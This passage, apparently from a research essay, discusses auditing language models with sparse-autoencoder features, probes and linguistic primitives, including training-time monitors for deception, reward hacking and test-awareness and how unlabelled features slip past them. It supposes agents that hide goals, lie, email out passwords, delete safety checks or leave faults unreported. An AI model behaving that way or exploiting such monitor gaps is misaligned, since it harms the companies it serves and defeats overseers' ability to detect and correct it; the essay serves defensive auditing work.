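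They add that an unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, she can label texts for the concept herself and test it without the SAE. For instance, if a feature suggests that a model favours its own maker's products, an auditor can compare the model's advice about those products with its advice about equivalent ones. A monitor that relies on the feature reproduces every error the feature makes.

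*AuditBench* gives only mixed support to the argument that SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. The agent didn't know the hidden behaviours in advance, which should have suited SAEs, but prompting found more of them than SAEs did. The argument could still be right, because it compares two uses of SAEs and doesn't imply that they are the best way to find unknown concepts in an audit.

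### Features in recent system cards

Developers already use internal features when they assess new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) has a section on white-box investigations, which examine a model's internals. The section covers how representations changed during training and experiments that suppressed the model's representation of being tested. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes three kinds of tool as practical aids in its alignment assessment: SAE features, English descriptions of activations, and graphs that trace how features affect one another.

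Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the model's system card. The SAE's features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the features that mattered, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much a small change in a feature would affect the output.

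None of these labels is a semantic prime, but auditors can still get some use out of the features without knowing whether they are basic.

*Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and monitored features for deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested. The features came from an unsupervised method, but the search is supervised because people chose which concepts to monitor. A feature for a harmful behaviour could be active in every transcript without raising an alarm if nobody had connected it with one of those concepts. So the calculation with 60% and 90% applies to this system as much as to a monitor built from primes, although nobody knows the real percentages.

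### Matching the inventory to the question

Different audit questions call for different inventories:

| What the auditor wants to know | Where to start | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model tell a kind of lie for which there are good examples? | A probe for that kind of lie, trained on the original activations | The probe detects something else that the examples share |
| Does a probe detect disbelief, intention or obedience? | Semantic primes with roles, used to design test cases | Some test cases are hard to write or label |
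| Who ended up with the money, data or access? | Schank's acts and roles | They reveal little about motives |
| Did the model bring about the harm or allow it? | Jackendoff's CAUSE and LET | The model may not represent the difference in this way |
| Is the model hiding something that isn't on any list? | Varied prompts, with SAE features or English descriptions of activations | The auditor may not see what a clue implies |

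For the second, third and fourth questions, a linguist's list can be useful even if the model doesn't use its entries internally. Suppose an AI agent has access to a company's accounts and passwords. If it pays a stranger, the company loses the money, but if it emails a stranger a password, the company still has the password. An auditor who looked only for what was missing would find the payment but not the leak. Schank's distinction between transferring possession (ATRANS) and transferring information (MTRANS) would remind her to check for both.

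An agent can cause a failure by deleting a safety check, or let one happen by noticing a fault and not reporting it. Jackendoff's primitives CAUSE and LET distinguish these cases. An auditor who tested only for harmful actions would miss the second.

For the last question, she shouldn't start from a list of primes or deception types. If she found a feature that changed the model's behaviour but couldn't label it convincingly, she should record the effect and leave the feature unnamed, since it might represent an unfamiliar concept. Assigning it to the nearest category would make the audit look more complete than it was.

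A company or regulator might also want assurance that a model has no hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues consider a narrower claim, that a model doesn't believe it has one particular goal, and conclude that current lie detectors are far from supporting even that with at least 95% confidence. Their best probe on GLM 5.1, an open model, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91, and that was for lies they had prompted the model to tell.
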